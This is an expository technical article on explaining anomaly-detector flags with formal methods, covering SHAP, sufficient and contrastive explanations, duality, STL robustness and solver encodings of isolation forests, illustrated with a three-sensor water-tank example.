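# Explaining Anomaly Flags from Machine-Learning Systems with Formal Specification and Verification

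## What is an anomaly flag, and what would count as explaining it?

Anomaly detection uses statistics and machine learning to find observations that depart from what is normal for a system. Banks run it on card payments, factories on machine sensors, and hospitals on scans and patient records. A detector is a trained model that gives each case an anomaly score or a label. When the score passes a threshold, the detector raises a flag, and a person has to decide what to do about it. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, pointed out that most detectors give no reason for a flag. Without a reason, the analyst doesn't know which of hundreds or thousands of readings to check first, and may overlook the ones that matter and dismiss a real anomaly.

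A post-hoc explanation gives a reason for a flag after the model has produced it, without changing the model. Some methods for producing these explanations come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs, circuits and other systems, whereas ordinary testing only tries examples. A proof is useful only if it answers the question someone asked, and "why this flag?" can mean at least three different things.

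### From normal data to a flag

Detectors learn mostly from normal cases. Real faults are rare and varied, and hardly anybody has a representative, labelled collection of them. So the standard approach, as Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, describe it, is to build a model of normality and treat departures from it as suspect. In their formal version normal behaviour follows a probability density p⁺, and a case x is an anomaly if

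p⁺(x) ≤ τ

for some small threshold τ. Nobody knows p⁺ for a real pump or a real patient. The detector estimates it from data, or estimates just enough of it to draw a line. Many detectors then output a score that runs the opposite way from the density, for example −log p(x), so that rarer cases score higher.

Someone still has to choose the threshold above which a score is flagged. One way is to fix a tolerable false-alarm rate α, run the detector over normal data, and set the threshold so that only a share α of the scores lies above it. A larger α means fewer missed anomalies but more false alarms, which Ruff and colleagues consider worthwhile in medical diagnosis or fraud detection but not in continuous monitoring. With an α of 1%, a sensor that takes a reading every minute, or 1,440 a day, would raise about 14 false alarms a day if all its readings are normal. The training data may also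 contain anomalies that nobody noticed. If a machine was already wearing out while engineers collected the data, the detector may learn the wear as normal.

Three types of detector are common. An isolation forest builds many trees, each of which cuts the data at random values until every case sits alone. It scores a case by its average path length, the average number of cuts needed to isolate it, which *Extending Decision Predicate Graphs for Comprehensive Explanation of Isolation Forest* (2025) compares with the length expected for a dataset of that size. Shorter paths give higher scores. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a case into a shorter code and reconstructs the case from it, and its score is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. A one-class support vector machine maps the training data into a space where a simple surface can enclose or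 separate off most of it, and scores a new case by how far it falls on the wrong side of that surface.

Depending on the detector, "anomalous" means easy to isolate, hard to reconstruct, or outside a boundary. Two detectors trained on the same data can therefore disagree about a case without either being broken.

For a concrete case, take a water tank with three sensors and a detector much simpler than any of these:

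score = |level − 50|/10 + |pressure − 3|/0.5 + |temperature − 20|/5

The score is a distance from a normal operating point with a level of 50 cm, a pressure of 3 bar and a temperature of 20 °C. The divisors put the three readings on a common scale. The detector flags any case that scores above 4.5. One case has a level of 80 cm, a pressure of 4 bar and a temperature of 30 °C. The level contributes 30/10 = 3, the pressure 1/0.5 = 2 and the temperature 10/5 = 2. The total is 7, so the detector flags the case.

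Even this detector loses information, because it uses absolute values. A level of 20 cm contributes the same 3 as a level of 80 cm, so the number 7 can't be used to tell whether the tank is overfull or nearly empty.

### Three things "why" can mean

An engineer looking at the flagged tank may want to know why the detector flagged it. The answer depends only on the formula and the threshold, so it stays correct even if the threshold is badly chosen and the tank is fine. Two kinds of explanation answer this question. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of readings that guarantees the flag whatever the other readings are. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of readings that could be changed to remove the flag.

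The engineer may instead want to know how the flagged case differs from normal data. For example, a tank that usually holds about 50 cm of water now holds 80 cm. Finding such differences doesn't require examining the detector's internals, or even having a detector. Temporal-logic formulas with thresholds fitted to normal and flagged recordings give this kind of explanation. So do repairs, which are altered versions of a flagged case that show what a normal one could have looked like, though a repair that has to pass the detector also carries some information about the detector.

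Very often, though, the engineer wants to know what went wrong in the tank, such as a stuck valve, a failed heater or a bad sensor. Methods that trace abnormal behaviour to a component are meant to identify this, and they need some model of the system. Finding the moments at which a recording breaks a specification helps only partly, because it shows when the trouble occurred but not what caused it.

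The same readings, and so the same detector score of 7, can come from different faults. Suppose the tank is sealed and two metres tall, with air trapped above the water. Raising the water from 50 to 80 cm compresses the air column from 150 to 120 cm, which by Boyle's law is enough to raise the gauge pressure from 3 bar to about 4. One fault, too much water, then explains both the level and the pressure. If a regulator instead holds the air pressure steady, the extra 30 cm of water adds only about 0.03 bar at the bottom, so the high pressure must have a separate cause.

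The pressure reading might also be wrong. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, separate measurement anomalies, where the process is normal but the recorded value is wrong, from mechanistic anomalies, where the process itself has changed. In their example, also a pressure reading in an industrial plant, a faulty sensor calls for recalibration or replacement, while a changed process may require someone to intervene in the plant. The two can be distinguished by their downstream effects, because only a real change in pressure affects the variables that depend on it. Suhr and colleagues show that the data cannot distinguish them when the affected variable has nothing downstream of it and both kinds of fault produce the same distribution of values.

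Security work has the same gap between a flag and a diagnosis. In *Diagnosing Unknown Attacks in Smart Homes Using Abductive Reasoning* (2024), an isolation forest flags unusual network traffic, and a separate logic program works backwards from the flagged events to identify the class of attack and the security requirement it violated. The forest supplies only the flagged events, and the rest of the diagnosis comes from a hand-written description of the home system.

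These questions are easy to confuse. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2022) illustrates this with card fraud. The bank wants to catch people who obtain goods or money by unethical means, but its detector can catch only payments higher than any before and payments from places where the card has never been used. An explanation program might report that a payment was anomalous because it happened at midnight. That would be a false explanation of the flag, because the detector does not use the time of day, even if the payment is fraudulent and midnight is an odd time for this customer to shop. A statistical oddity may also be harmless. Siddiqui and colleagues mention an employee whose burst of copying and printing looks like a security threat but has an innocent explanation.

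A detector can also judge a case correctly for bad reasons. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied a detector that scores product photographs by their distance from photographs of undamaged products. Its F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, at best 1) was above 0.9 for bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. When the researchers traced the anomaly scores back to parts of each image, they found that much of the score came from the actual defect, but a fair share came from fine, high-frequency detail in the background.

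So they replaced the software's crude method of shrinking images with a better one that smooths such detail away. Image quality improved, but the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, and F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80. An inspector who asked only what was wrong with a given bottle would have received a correct answer throughout and learned nothing about this. Discovering it required a question about the detector. The tracing method was an ordinary attribution technique with no proof attached, so useful answers do not always require a proof.

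### What feature-importance scores return

The usual tool for explaining a flag is SHAP, which assigns a number to each reading. It uses Shapley values, a way of dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. With all the readings hidden, the expected score is the average score. Revealing the readings one at a time changes the expected score, and a reading's Shapley value is the change it causes, averaged over every possible order. The values add up to the difference between this case's score and the average score. For the tank, SHAP returns 3 for the level, 2 for the pressure and 2 for the temperature when the normal operating point is the only comparison case. All three are somewhat lower when the comparison is a set of ordinary cases.

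While a reading is hidden, SHAP has to average over values it might have had, and it can either keep or break the correlations between features when it does so. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods on a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index, which the model did not use, had an importance of zero when the correlations were broken, but got a share of the credit when they were kept, because it is correlated with features the model did use.

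Chen and colleagues call the first result true to the model and the second true to the data, and argue that each has its uses. A person refused a loan needs the result that is true to the bank's model, while a biologist looking for genes that matter is better off with the one that is true to the data. Likewise, explaining an anomaly flag can mean showing why the detector raised it or how the flagged data differ from normal data. Somebody who runs SHAP on a flag without checking the setting does not know which of these the SHAP values describe.

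Neither version finds faults. Birihanu and Lendák (2025), in *Explainable correlation-based anomaly detection for Industrial Control Systems*, applied SHAP to flags from water-treatment and other industrial data. They present SHAP as a way to identify the root causes of anomalies, but they also rightly acknowledge that such explanations concern "the model's causal effects, not the domain's causal effects", which undercuts that claim.

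SHAP scores also don't guarantee whether the flag would remain if some reading changed. For the tank, we can work this out from 3, 2 and 2 because the anomaly score is a plain sum. In general this isn't possible, and the SHAP scores can even lead to the wrong conclusion.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is 1. If the first input is 0, the output is 3/2 when the second is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and only a change to the first input can alter it. In SHAP's calculation, the average output is 3/4 with neither input revealed, and revealing the first raises it by 1/4 to 1. If the second input is already revealed, the average is 5/4, and revealing the first lowers it by 1/4 to 1. These changes cancel, so SHAP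 gives the first input an importance of 0 and the second 1/4, even though only the first matters here. Both ways of averaging give this result because the inputs are independent.

The first input's average contribution is correctly calculated as zero, but an average contribution is different from what determines the output. The example was also built to show this difference, so it leaves open how often this happens in practice. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's top five features with those from a version they rebuilt on logical definitions of explanation, using eleven datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. The comparison uses their own definition as the standard, so the figures measure how much the two notions of importance differ and do not by themselves show that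 SHAP misled anyone.

### Specifications, solvers and counterexamples

Formal verification starts from a specification, which states required or normal behaviour in a language exact enough for a program to check. For example, a program can check "the level in the tank never exceeds 90 cm" but not "the tank should not get too full".

A solver is a program that takes a set of constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that no such values exist. To check the claim that the tank detector flags every case with a level of 100 cm, an engineer asks the solver for a counterexample, which would have a level of 100 cm, a score of at most 4.5, and any pressure and temperature. The level alone adds 5 to the score and the other terms cannot be negative, so no counterexample exists and the claim holds for every pressure and temperature. A million random trials would also have found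 no exception, but they would not have proved that none exists.

The same claim fails for a level of 80 cm. The solver can find a counterexample, which is a concrete case that breaks the specification. For example, 80 cm, 3 bar and 20 degrees scores 3 and raises no flag. Sufficient and contrastive explanations both come from these two kinds of result.

Model checking is a similar method for systems whose state changes over time. *Verifiable biology* (Konur, Gheorghe and Krasnogor, 2023) gives the example of a cell that makes a fluorescent protein. A biologist wants to know whether the number of active protein molecules can ever exceed some limit. The biologist writes a finite model of the cell and states the requirement, that the number never exceeds the limit, in temporal logic, a notation with operators for "at every future moment" and "at some future moment". The model checker then searches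 every state the model can reach. It returns "yes" if the requirement holds, or "no" with a counterexample, in this case a sequence of states that leads over the limit.

The main obstacle is the number of states. A plant with 30 valves, each open or shut, already has 2³⁰ states, more than a billion. One way to deal with this is statistical model checking, which runs a limited number of simulations and gives an approximate answer with a confidence level instead of a proof.

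Any such proof covers only the formal model. A model of a cell simplifies the cell, so a conclusion correctly proved about the model may be false of the cell itself. A trained detector is a better subject in this respect because it is already a mathematical function, and the solver can work on it directly if it is small enough. However, a proof about the detector does not show whether the inlet valve is stuck.

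### Signal temporal logic

Sensible requirements on the tank's sensor recordings involve time. For example, the level may rise to 80 cm for a moment during filling, but it should then come down. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for writing such requirements. Its simplest statements compare a measured value with a number. "Not", "and" and "or" combine statements, and two operators add time windows. "Always" requires a statement to hold at every moment in a window, and "eventually" requires it to hold at least once in the window.

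A recording satisfies a formula or it does not, but STL also has a measure of how comfortably, called robustness. Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification*, give the standard rules:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| value ≥ b | value − b |
| not F | robustness of F with its sign reversed |
| F and G | the smaller of the two |
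| F or G | the larger of the two |
| always F, from time t₁ to t₂ | the smallest value of F's robustness in the window |
| eventually F, from time t₁ to t₂ | the largest value of F's robustness in the window |

Above zero, the recording satisfies the formula. Their worked example is a signal with the values 2, 1.1, 1, 0 and −1 at steps 0 to 4, and the formula "eventually, between steps 1 and 4, the signal is above 1". Subtracting 1 from each value in the window leaves 0.1, 0, −1 and −2. The largest is 0.1, so the signal satisfies the formula, barely. With "always" in place of "eventually" the robustness would be the smallest of the four, −2, a clear failure. (A classifier's robustness is an unrelated idea: small changes to the input leave its answer the same.)

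The value depends on a single moment, so changes at any other moment have no effect. This makes it hard to use in programs that learn formulas by gradual adjustment. A smooth average weighted towards the largest value can address this problem, but it can also misclassify a satisfied formula as violated. For this signal, one such average does so, with a value of −0.202.

Comparing margins in different units can also be misleading. For the flagged tank and the requirement "level below 90 cm and pressure below 5 bar", the margins are 10 cm and 1 bar, so pressure appears to be the tighter constraint because 1 is less than 10. Dividing by the scales in the detector's score, 10 cm and 0.5 bar, gives margins of 1 for level and 2 for pressure, which makes level the tighter constraint.

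The limits in that requirement came from an engineer who knew the tank. When nobody knows the right limits, parametric STL leaves them as parameters and fits them to data. Either way, violating the specification and being flagged are separate events. The flagged case, at 80 cm and 4 bar, meets the requirement but still scores 7. A tank at 5.1 bar with a normal level and temperature violates the requirement but scores only 4.2, too low for a flag. An STL formula that nobody has checked against the detector's decisions can therefore describe the tank accurately and still not explain any of the flags.

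## Which readings were enough to raise the flag, and which changes would clear it?

Sufficient and contrastive explanations are defined using the detector's score and threshold, so unlike STL formulas, they always describe the detector. The flagged tank's score of 7 exceeded the threshold of 4.5. Its level of 80 cm contributed 3, and its pressure of 4 bar and temperature of 30 °C contributed 2 each.

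We assume for now that the three readings vary independently, each over a range that includes its normal value. Water and trapped air don't really behave like that. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that under this assumption sufficient explanations are still correct but may be longer than necessary, and contrastive explanations are suspect because the altered case may never occur.

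### Two definitions, one query

Call the flagged case v, and let x stand for any case the detector could receive. A set of readings X is enough for the flag if

for every x that agrees with v on the readings in X, score(x) > 4.5.

A set of readings Y can clear the flag if

there is an x that agrees with v on the readings outside Y, and score(x) ≤ 4.5.

A set of readings X is a sufficient explanation if it is enough to raise the flag, but would not be enough if any reading were removed from it. A set Y is a contrastive explanation if changing its readings can clear the flag, but could not if any reading were removed from the set. These sets are "smallest" only in the sense that they contain no unnecessary readings, so the same flag can have one sufficient explanation with two readings and another with five.

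The first definition covers every possible x, and there are infinitely many when readings are continuous. But "the flag stays for every x" means the same as "no x clears the flag", and a solver can search for an x that does. Both definitions therefore lead to the same query, which checks whether the score can still fall to 4.5 or below when a given set of readings is fixed at its flagged values. If it can't, the fixed readings were enough to raise the flag. If it can, changing the other readings can clear the flag, and the solver returns an example of readings that do so.

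For the tank, the lowest possible score is the sum of the fixed readings' contributions, since every free reading can return to normal and contribute nothing.

| Readings fixed at their flagged values | Lowest possible score | Is the flag guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| level, pressure, temperature | 7 | yes |
| level, pressure | 5 | yes |
| level, temperature | 5 | yes |
| pressure, temperature | 4 | no |
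| level | 3 | no |
| pressure | 2 | no |
| temperature | 2 | no |
| none | 0 | no |

The sufficient explanations are therefore {level, pressure} and {level, temperature}. The contrastive ones are {level} and {pressure, temperature}.

A contrastive explanation lists which readings to change but not by how much. With pressure and temperature still at their flagged values, the level may contribute at most 0.5 to the score, so changing it alone clears the flag only if the new level is between 45 and 55 cm. Draining the tank to 60 cm would leave the score at 5, and the flag would remain. In the other set, pressure and temperature may together contribute at most 1.5, as they would at 3.5 bar and 22.5 °C. Returning just one of them to normal would also leave the score at 5.

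Sufficient explanations have the opposite limitation, because they cover only the exact flagged values. The set {level, pressure} guarantees a flag at 80 cm and 4 bar, but the definition doesn't cover 81 cm. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces the exact values with ranges and shows that this leaves both lists of sets unchanged. With the pressure at 4 bar, any level above 75 cm or below 25 cm guarantees the flag. With the level at 80 cm, any pressure above 3.75 bar is enough. The two ranges can't be combined, because 76 cm and 3.8 bar contribute only 4.2 between them, which is too little to guarantee the flag. Widening one range therefore limits how far a program can widen the other.

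Contrastive explanations are also useful to an attacker. Létoffé and colleagues note that each one corresponds to an adversarial example, an input altered in as few places as possible to change a model's answer. An intruder can hide an overfull tank by faking only the level sensor's reading, using any value from 45 to 55 cm.

### Finding one explanation

A table with eight rows can be filled in by hand, but a detector with 30 readings would need more than a billion rows, so programs use the deletion algorithm instead. It starts with every reading fixed, which guarantees the flag. Then it releases one reading and uses the solver to check whether the score can now fall to the threshold or below. If the score can't, the reading is unnecessary and stays free. If it can, the program fixes the reading again. The program then repeats the check for each remaining reading.

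Here is the run for the tank, in the order level, pressure, temperature:

| Reading released | Readings still fixed | Solver's answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| level | pressure, temperature | yes: 50 cm gives a score of 4 | keep level |
| pressure | level, temperature | no: the score can't go below 5 | drop pressure |
| temperature | level | yes: 3 bar and 20 °C give a score of 3 | keep temperature |

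The algorithm returns {level, temperature} after three solver calls. In general, it makes one call per reading. The time per call depends on the detector and on how a program translates it for the solver.

The program doesn't have to check the level again, even though it made that decision while the pressure was still fixed. Releasing more readings only adds to the cases the solver can consider, so a case that removed the flag earlier still removes it. One pass is enough because of this property, which Marques-Silva (2022) calls monotonicity in the survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*.

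The result does, however, depend on the order in which the program tries the readings. The pressure dropped out only because the program tried it before the temperature. With the temperature first, the result would have been {level, pressure}. Pressure and temperature contributed 2 each, so the detector gives no reason to prefer either set. An engineer who sees only {level, temperature} may inspect the heater without learning that the level and pressure were also enough to raise the flag. Readings that the program tries early are more likely to drop out, so it makes sense to start with those that the engineer can't interpret or act on.

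The same loop finds contrastive explanations if it starts with every reading free to change, then fixes each one in turn if the flag can still be cleared. If it tries level first, then pressure, then temperature, it returns {pressure, temperature}. If it tries level last, it returns {level}.

The algorithm is useful even for models that people can read. Marques-Silva gives the example of a small decision tree that classifies tic-tac-toe boards. For one board, the path through the tree tests five features, but two of them guarantee the answer whatever the other three are, so the obvious explanation, which lists all five, includes three unnecessary features. Marques-Silva adds that the number of unnecessary tests on a path can grow without limit as the number of features grows.

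### Each list determines the other

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The tank's contrastive explanations are {level} and {pressure, temperature}. To hit both, a set needs the level and one of the other two readings, so the minimal hitting sets are {level, pressure} and {level, temperature}, which are the sufficient explanations. Conversely, a set hits both sufficient explanations if it contains either the level or both the pressure and the temperature, so their minimal hitting sets are the contrastive explanations.

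*From contrastive to abductive explanations and back again* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for every classifier, a set of readings is sufficient for the flag exactly when it shares at least one reading with every contrastive set. Suppose a sufficient set and a contrastive set had no reading in common. Then someone could clear the flag by changing the contrastive set while leaving the sufficient set alone, which contradicts the guarantee that the sufficient set is enough to raise the flag. Conversely, suppose a set shares a reading with every contrastive set but isn't sufficient. Then some change outside the set clears the flag, and the changed readings include a contrastive set that shares no reading with the first set, which is again a contradiction.

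The theorem adapts Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on finding faulty components in machines. It implies that if changing one reading alone can clear the flag, as changing the level can, that reading belongs to every sufficient explanation. A reading that appears in no sufficient explanation appears in no contrastive one either, so an engineer trying to understand the flag can ignore it.

Duality also lets a program list all the explanations without going through every subset. It keeps two lists, and uses the sufficient sets found so far to propose the next candidate for a contrastive set. For the tank:

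1. Both lists are empty, so the first candidate is to change nothing. The flag stays, of course. The program runs the deletion algorithm on all three readings and records {level, temperature} as sufficient.
2. The next candidate must hit that set. The program tries {level}. The solver finds a case with no flag, so {level} is contrastive.
3. The next candidate must hit {level, temperature} without containing {level}, which leaves {temperature}. Changing the temperature alone can't clear the flag, so the other two readings must be enough for it. Deletion removes neither of them, and the program records {level, pressure} as sufficient.
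4. A candidate must now hit both sufficient sets without using the level. Only {pressure, temperature} does, and the solver confirms that it is contrastive.
5. No further candidate exists, so both lists are complete.

Every failed candidate yields a new sufficient set, and every successful one is a new contrastive set. With three readings, the run takes eight solver calls, the same as the number of rows in the table, so it saves no calls. It saves calls when there are more readings and the explanations are few compared with the possible subsets.

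Hitting sets also help with the harder task of finding a sufficient explanation with the fewest readings, which the deletion algorithm doesn't guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, gave a method that starts by fixing no readings. Each time the solver finds a counterexample, the method records which readings changed, then fixes the smallest set that includes at least one changed reading from every counterexample so far. The first set that guarantees the flag therefore has the fewest readings possible. In the worst case, the number of solver calls grows exponentially. Even so, according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), using contrastive examples this way often takes less computation than searching for the smallest explanation directly.

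Finding the contrastive explanations for a single decision tree doesn't require a solver. Each path to a different answer conflicts with the case on some set of readings, and the minimal sets among these are the contrastive explanations. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) uses this to compute all of them efficiently, which isn't possible in general for sufficient explanations.

### From 2018 to current work

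Two groups independently developed sufficient explanations in 2018. The first paper, *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* by Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), covers classifiers that compute a probability and answer "yes" when it passes a threshold, much as a detector does with its score. Their program compiles the classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart that gives the same answer as the classifier for every input, and computes explanations from the diagram. They defined a prime-implicant explanation as the smallest set of features that makes the remaining ones irrelevant to the decision.

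One of their examples is a classifier for university admissions with four yes-or-no features: work experience, a first application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. They print its decision for all 16 possible applicants, so it is easy to check the theory by hand. A student with all four features gets in, and there are three sufficient explanations:

- work experience and grades
- first application, exam and grades
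- work experience, first application and exam

Duality then predicts that the contrastive explanations are five of the six possible pairs of features, because each of those pairs hits all three sets and no single feature does. The table of applicants matches this prediction. The student would still get in after losing any one of the four features, but would be rejected after losing any pair except the first application and the exam.

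Compiling a model can produce an exponentially large diagram. Later in 2018, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva avoided the diagram by translating the model into constraints and querying a solver separately about each feature, as in the tank's deletion run. Their method works for any model that can be expressed as constraints a solver can handle, and they demonstrated it on neural networks.

According to Marques-Silva's timeline, definitions and duality came first, then faster methods for particular kinds of model, and from 2022, work on which inputs are likely. Some of that later work addresses the size of explanations, since one with dozens of readings isn't much help. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) accept a set of features if fixing them makes the answer sufficiently probable, rather than guaranteed.

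In the tank example, if the pressure is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 5 bar and the temperature anywhere from 0 to 40 °C, a level of 80 cm alone produces a flag with a probability of about 93%, so {level} looks like a good short explanation. That probability comes mostly from the assumed distribution. A real tank is near 3 bar and 20 °C most of the time, and under those conditions a level of 80 cm scores about 3 and raises no flag.

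Létoffé and colleagues give two further variants in their 2026 overview. One applies to numeric outputs, and treats an output as unchanged if it moves by no more than a chosen amount δ. An engineer can use it to ask why the score is 7, which is a different question from why there is a flag, even for the same case. For δ = 1 the answer is all three readings, because returning any one of them to normal lowers the score by at least 2.

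In the other variant, "for every x" covers only the cases in a sample, such as the training data. Checking a set is then quick, and the detector can be a black box. Létoffé and colleagues call these explanations rigorous, but the guarantee is much weaker. If every logged case with a level of 80 cm happened to be flagged, {level} would count as a sufficient explanation, even though the detector does not flag 80 cm, 3 bar and 20 °C.

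Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) extend the method beyond machine learning in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*. They explain the decisions of finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. One of their tests used an automaton with 30,590 states that combines 98 signatures for inspecting network traffic. For this automaton, a sufficient explanation is a smallest set of characters in a message that is enough to determine whether the message matches any of the signatures.

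### When one flag has many explanations

The tank has two sufficient explanations, and which one the deletion algorithm returns depends on the order in which it tries deleting the readings. This problem has been there since the 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues, which includes a worked example with two inputs, either of which is enough for the answer by itself. In *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023) object that when there are many explanations, a user can't tell which one to rely on.

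A single flag can have an unmanageable number of explanations. Suppose a detector monitors ten tanks with two sensors each and raises a flag when every tank has at least one sensor reading high. If all twenty sensors read high, clearing the flag requires both sensors on at least one tank to return to normal, so there are ten contrastive explanations. A sufficient explanation takes one sensor from each tank, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Cuartas Granada and colleagues trace this kind of growth to duality. When no two explanations of one kind share a member, each explanation of the other kind takes one member from each of them. If they all have at least two members, each additional one at least doubles the number of combinations.

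Yu and colleagues reply by counting. The formal feature attribution of a reading is the share of all sufficient explanations that contain it:

attribution of a reading = (sufficient explanations containing it) / (all sufficient explanations)

For the tank, the level gets 1, and the pressure and temperature get 0.5 each. The result no longer depends on the order in which a program tries the readings, and a reading gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant to the flag.

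One of their own examples has the same pattern. A set of boosted trees (many small decision trees whose outputs are added together) predicts that a person with a bachelor's degree earns less than $50,000. The degree is enough for this prediction when combined with either working at most 40 hours a week or being separated. Education therefore gets 1, and hours and marital status get 0.5 each. SHAP gave some weight to the person's family relationship, which appears in neither explanation. So did LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the case.

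Computing the exact shares requires the complete list of sufficient explanations. When listing them all takes too long, Yu and colleagues stop early and estimate the shares from those found so far. They search for contrastive sets and collect the sufficient ones from failed candidates, as in the tank's run, because they found that this yields many sufficient sets early. In their tests on images, the partial counts moved steadily towards the final ones, but they say that whether this happens in general is still an open question.

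Across eleven tabular datasets, the feature rankings from LIME and SHAP barely agreed with those from formal feature attribution. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means identical order, the averages for SHAP ranged from −0.39 to 0.27, and those for LIME were similar. Yu and colleagues conclude that both methods are quite erroneous. That follows only if formal feature attribution is the right measure of importance, a condition they state in their closing remarks.

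The share of explanations that include a feature may not be a good measure of its importance. The admitted student has three sufficient explanations, and each of the four features is in exactly two of them, so all four score 2/3. Yet work experience and good grades are enough as a pair, while the exam and the first application appear only in groups of three. Yu and colleagues anticipate this criticism and offer a weighted version, in which an explanation with two features counts 1/2 for each and one with three counts 1/3. In their experiments the two versions gave almost identical results once put on the same scale, but for the student the weighted version scores work experience and good grades above the other two features.

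Létoffé and colleagues combine the explanations differently. Their corrected version of SHAP keeps the Shapley calculation but gives a set of readings a value of 1 if it guarantees the answer and 0 if it doesn't. As readings are added one at a time, the value jumps from 0 to 1 at some point. A reading's score is the share of possible orders in which adding it causes the jump. For the tank, the level causes the jump in four of the six orders, and the pressure and the temperature in one each.

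| Feature | Formal feature attribution | Weighted version | Corrected SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank: level | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Tank: pressure | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Tank: temperature | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Student: work experience | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Student: grades | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Student: exam | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Student: first application | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

All three methods rank the tank's level first, as ordinary SHAP did with scores of 3, 2 and 2. But the level's score is twice the pressure's in one column and four times the pressure's in another, so the ratios don't mean much by themselves.

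The choice of scoring method can also change the order of the steps. Cuartas Granada and colleagues apply formal feature attribution to a 13-step maze path that an automaton rejects. The path has eight sufficient explanations. The counting method gives step 11 the highest score, 0.625, because it is in five of them. The last step is in only one, so it gets 0.125, tied for the lowest score of any step that appears in an explanation. But that explanation consists of the last step alone, because no 13-step path that ends with a move to the right can succeed. By duality, every correction of the path must change the last step, the only one that cannot be left as it is. Corrected SHAP, computed from the same eight explanations, ranks the last step first with 0.41 and step 11 second with 0.24.

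Formal feature attribution, which Cuartas Granada and colleagues call an unbiased measure of influence, removes the bias that comes from the order of deletion. But counting every explanation equally is also a choice, and it favours readings that have many interchangeable partners. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) develops other ways to turn a list of explanations into one score per feature. The solver proves which sets of readings are sufficient to raise the flag, but its proofs don't determine which scoring formula is right.

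It is often better not to compute scores. In the example with ten tanks, each of the twenty sensors gets 0.5, so an engineer can't tell from the scores which sensor to check first. The list of 1,024 sufficient explanations is no more helpful. The ten contrastive explanations fit on a few lines and show that the flag will clear as soon as both sensors on any one tank return to normal.

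## Can a solver handle the detectors that are in use?

The tank's score is easy for a solver because it consists of straight pieces. The term |level − 50|/10 is one straight line above 50 cm and another below it. Three such terms give 2³ = 8 combinations, and within each the score is linear. Real detectors have far more pieces, and some have no straight pieces.

The deletion algorithm is the same for every detector, but the solver's running time depends heavily on the type of detector.

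### Isolation forests

An isolation forest's score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the average path length and c is the expected length, about 10.2 for a sample of 256 cases. The score always falls as h grows, so "score above 0.6" means the same as "h below about 7.5". The flag is therefore a bound on the average path length, even though the score formula isn't linear.

To express h in constraints, a program gives each leaf, or end point of a tree, a variable that is 1 if the case ends there and 0 otherwise. Exactly one leaf per tree has the value 1. Here is a forest of two small trees for the tank:

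| Variable | Condition for reaching the leaf | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | level above 70 cm | 1 |
| a₂ | level at most 70 cm, temperature above 27 °C | 2 |
| a₃ | level at most 70 cm, temperature at most 27 °C | 6 |
| b₁ | pressure above 3.8 bar | 1 |
| b₂ | pressure at most 3.8 bar, level above 75 cm | 2 |
| b₃ | pressure at most 3.8 bar, level at most 75 cm | 6 |

A path length of 6 consists of two cuts and a correction of about 4, because eleven training cases remained together in that leaf. The average path length is

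h = (a₁ + 2a₂ + 6a₃ + b₁ + 2b₂ + 6b₃)/2

which is linear in the leaf variables. Further constraints connect the leaves to the readings, so that a₁ = 1 requires a level above 70 cm. They also rule out impossible combinations such as a₃ with b₂, which would need a level that is both at most 70 and above 75 cm.

Suppose the forest flags any case with h below 3. The tank at 80 cm, 4 bar and 30 °C reaches a₁ and b₁, so h is 1. To check whether the level alone was enough for the flag, the program fixes it at 80 cm and uses the solver to find the largest possible h. The first tree can only give a₁, and the longest path still possible in the second leads to b₂, so h is at most 1.5 and the flag is guaranteed. Pressure and temperature together are also enough, but neither is enough alone.

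The sufficient explanations are therefore {level} and {pressure, temperature}, and the contrastive ones are {level, pressure} and {level, temperature}. With the simple score as the detector, the same readings gave the two lists the other way round.

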